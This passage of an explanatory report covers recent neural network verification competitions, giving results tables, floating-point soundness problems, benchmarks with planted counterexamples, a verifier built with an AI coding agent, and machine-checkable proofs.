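| 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At radius 8/255, the verifier settled nearly every image. Even if all the timeouts were safe, the standard network would be robust and correct on at most 36.83% of images, so a better verifier could hardly improve its result. At 2/255, the timeouts leave more uncertainty. The standard network is robust and correct on between 66.04% and 72.62% of images, and the wider network on between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network could therefore be more robust, although its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

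Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks reached the 1,000-second time limit without producing an answer. Together, they used almost 35 days of computing time.

The benchmark consists of ten images per network, chosen by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. For each network, it had timed out at 1,000 seconds on three images and taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds on another three. In the competition, where the limit averaged 360 seconds, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 instances (63.3%), compared with 42 under the longer limit. Because the images were deliberately chosen to be difficult, the 63.3% rate is much lower than the share of ordinary images that the verifier can settle.

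### Certificates for controllers

The competition also includes certificates for neural controllers, which, like ACAS Xu, have few inputs. One benchmark, cersyve, uses safety certificates of the kind described earlier, in which a second network marks out a set of safe states that the controller never leaves. The systems have two to six state variables. The verifier must check the certificate's conditions over the whole permitted state space, so there is no need to choose which small regions to check.

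Three tools settled all 12 cersyve instances in 2026, with six certificates valid and six invalid. Only α,β-CROWN did so in 2025. The networks are small, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and they include a model of how the system moves, so a proof applies to the real system only as far as that model is accurate.

Another benchmark concerns the stability of a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. A *Lyapunov function* assigns each state a number that falls at every step until the system reaches its target, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. If a verifier proves that the number always falls, the system must settle at its target. The benchmark divides the drone's states into rings according to the value of this function.

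α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, of which 68 held and 12 failed. No other tool settled more than nine. To avoid functions that many verifiers can't handle, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. The proofs apply to that approximation, and a separate argument would have to connect them to a real drone.

### A verifier written with an AI coding agent

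Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It came second overall, well ahead of tools that researchers had been developing for years. It had the best or joint-best score on 15 of the 24 main benchmarks, and the organisers counted none of its answers as incorrect.

Both developers knew the subject well. They also work on nnenum, an older verifier, and Bak helps organise the competition, as do members of several other teams. Vibecheck mostly combines other researchers' published methods, though its developers think its splitting method may be new. So the result is good evidence that experts can now build a competitive verifier quickly, but it doesn't show that a newcomer could.

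A competition can reveal a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, so Vibecheck's clean record does not establish that it is sound. The same limit applies to hand-written tools.

### How rounding can invalidate a proof

Even a verifier with flawless logic can give a wrong answer because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, because the format has no room for the extra digit. As a result,

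(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

If this sum were a network's margin, a verifier using exact arithmetic would prove that the margin is 1 and the network is safe. A program that adds the numbers in the first order would compute a margin of 0, a tie. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores on different machines.

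The verifier's own calculations are also inexact. The verifier may compute a lower bound of 0.000001 when the true bound is slightly below zero, and wrongly report a proof.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker could deliberately exploit floating-point errors. Its first method starts from a trained network and searches for inputs that violate a complete verifier's robustness claim. Its second constructs a network whose structure and weights cause an incomplete verifier to give a wrong result. Rounding usually changes a score only slightly, so a failure requires a margin close to zero or a network that magnifies the error. An attacker who can choose the input or the network can look for these conditions.

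Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier must model rounding exactly or conservatively. A conservative verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the true one. PyRAT's developers say it handles rounding soundly on ordinary processors, but they don't extend this claim to GPUs, which provide much of the speed of modern verifiers.

Users also need a way to state which arithmetic they mean. The first version of VNN-LIB didn't provide one, so a user might want a guarantee about a 32-bit network while the verifier analysed an ideal one with exact numbers. Version 2.0 makes users declare the number type of every input and output. This makes the intended arithmetic explicit, but it doesn't ensure that a verifier handles rounding correctly.

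*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as a C program, including the libraries it needs. It provides 912 test programs, from single activation functions to whole networks, each with a known verdict. Developers can use them to test whether a verifier is right about the code that actually runs.

### When is a counterexample valid?

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. In 2025 the organisers found that the same input could violate a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results. The first required an exact violation on their own machine, and the second allowed a discrepancy of up to 10⁻⁶. The choice had a large effect on the number of answers counted as incorrect:

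| Tool (2025) | Exact violation required | Discrepancy of 10⁻⁶ allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 of the 200 instances as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 instances. Under the exact rule, NNV kept all its points and came first, but under the other rule it lost points on 19 instances and came last. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs.

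A tolerance can also make a safe instance count as unsafe. If the intended label's score exceeds its rival's by 5 × 10⁻⁷ everywhere in a region, the property holds, but a check that allows a discrepancy of 10⁻⁶ would wrongly accept any input in the region as a counterexample.

The 2026 rules distinguish three cases. The input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment:

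- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and refutes any tool that answered unsat.
- If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the answer earns full points but does not count against other tools.
- Otherwise, the answer is incorrect.

Under these rules, two contradictory answers can both earn full points, and this seems to have happened on a benchmark for adaptive cruise control. On its 50 instances, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance must have received both answers, yet no tool lost points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and accept that no fixed environment can settle such borderline cases for every machine.

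### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Organisers can catch more false proofs if they know the right answer beforehand. One way is to plant counterexamples in the networks, as *SoundnessBench* does. The counterexamples have to be hard to find because many verifiers begin with an attack, which would find an obvious one before the proof method started. The benchmark's 26 networks include image transformers and use several activation functions, because a verifier may handle one architecture or activation function correctly and another incorrectly.

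In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for all 50 SoundnessBench instances. CORA reported 18 of them as proved, and NeuralSAT reported 12. When the organisers allowed a discrepancy of 10⁻⁶, the two tools' incorrect-answer counts rose by exactly 18 and 12, so these 30 proofs were almost certainly false.

The 2026 version had 60 instances, some of them safe:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample | Incorrect | Undecided |
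|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |

α,β-CROWN's only incorrect answer in the whole competition came from this benchmark. CORA no longer reported any false proofs on it, but it didn't find any of the hidden counterexamples either.

Another benchmark encodes 3-SAT problems with known answers, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, as ReLU networks, using a construction similar to the one in the NP-completeness proof. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers on these problems in 2025, and SuperSimple gave 14 in 2026.

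### What the error counts include

The 2026 total of 1,135 incorrect answers overstates the number of false proofs because it also includes sat answers with a missing or invalid counterexample, which a user can catch by running the network. The published totals do not separate the two kinds of error. Agate, a new tool, accounts for 955 of the incorrect answers, and its developer attributes part of its poor performance to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The next highest counts were 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum, mostly from one sentence-classification benchmark.

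The same totals may also include undetected false proofs. On a benchmark of image transformers, the tool ACT reported proving all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's developers had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, three of them on ACAS Xu. The competition results can't show whether ACT's result reflects a large advance or a bug.

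Agreement between tools is some evidence that a proof is right, but it is weaker evidence when the tools share methods or code. For example, SuperSimple computes bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN, so an error in that library could affect both.

### Proofs that another program can check

A stronger safeguard is for the verifier to write down its proof so that a small separate program can check it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for verifiers that split ReLUs and solve linear problems. The proof is a tree in which each branching point records a split, and each end point contains a list of numbers that the checker can use to confirm that the case is impossible.

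The earlier network with output y = f₁ + f₂, where f₁ = ReLU(x) and f₂ = ReLU(−x), provides a small example. The claim is again that y cannot reach 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The verifier splits on the first ReLU and rewrites the equation for y as

y − f₁ − f₂ = 0.

| Case | Known bounds | Smallest possible value of y − f₁ − f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU active (x ≥ 0) | y ≥ 1.5, f₁ ≤ 1, f₂ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5 |
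| First ReLU inactive (x ≤ 0) | y ≥ 1.5, f₁ ≤ 0, f₂ ≤ 1 | 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5 |

In both cases the left side is at least 0.5, so it can't equal zero. A real network has many equations, and the list of numbers specifies how to multiply and add the equations to reach such a contradiction. *Farkas' lemma* guarantees that a suitable list exists whenever the linear constraints have no solution. The verifier may search for a long time to find the list, but the checker only has to do the arithmetic.

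The bounds also need proofs. In the first case, x ≥ 0, so the input to the second ReLU is negative or zero, and therefore f₂ ≤ 0. The verifier stores each step of this kind, called a *lemma*, with its own list of numbers.

These records can become very large. In the encoding that Isac and colleagues use, an ACAS Xu network has about 600 equations, one for each weighted sum and one for each ReLU. Reluplex needed 1.5 million splits to prove property 1 on 41 networks, which would leave about as many end points. Storing 600 eight-byte numbers for each end point would take about 7 GB, even without any lemmas.

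Isac and colleagues shrink proofs by removing unneeded lemmas. Whenever the verifier rules out a case, their program checks which bounds the contradiction used, traces the lemmas behind those bounds, and discards the rest. It then looks for more lemmas that the contradiction doesn't need. In their tests, the best version reduced the average proof size by 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark, and the checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

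The checker can also contain bugs, but it is much simpler than a verifier, so people can examine it more thoroughly. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues developed an independent checker for proofs from Marabou, the verifier that Irfan and colleagues used on small-drone networks. They hope it will help bring results from neural network verifiers into *interactive theorem provers*, programs in which people build computer-checked mathematical proofs.

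A checked proof removes most of the need to trust the verifier, but it applies only to a mathematical description of the network. If that description assumes exact arithmetic, rounding can make the running network behave differently. The method also requires piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU. The fastest verifiers avoid linear solvers for most of their work, so they would need another way to produce proofs.

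The competition doesn't yet require proofs for unsat answers. The organisers named this as a long-term goal in 2025 and repeated it in 2026.
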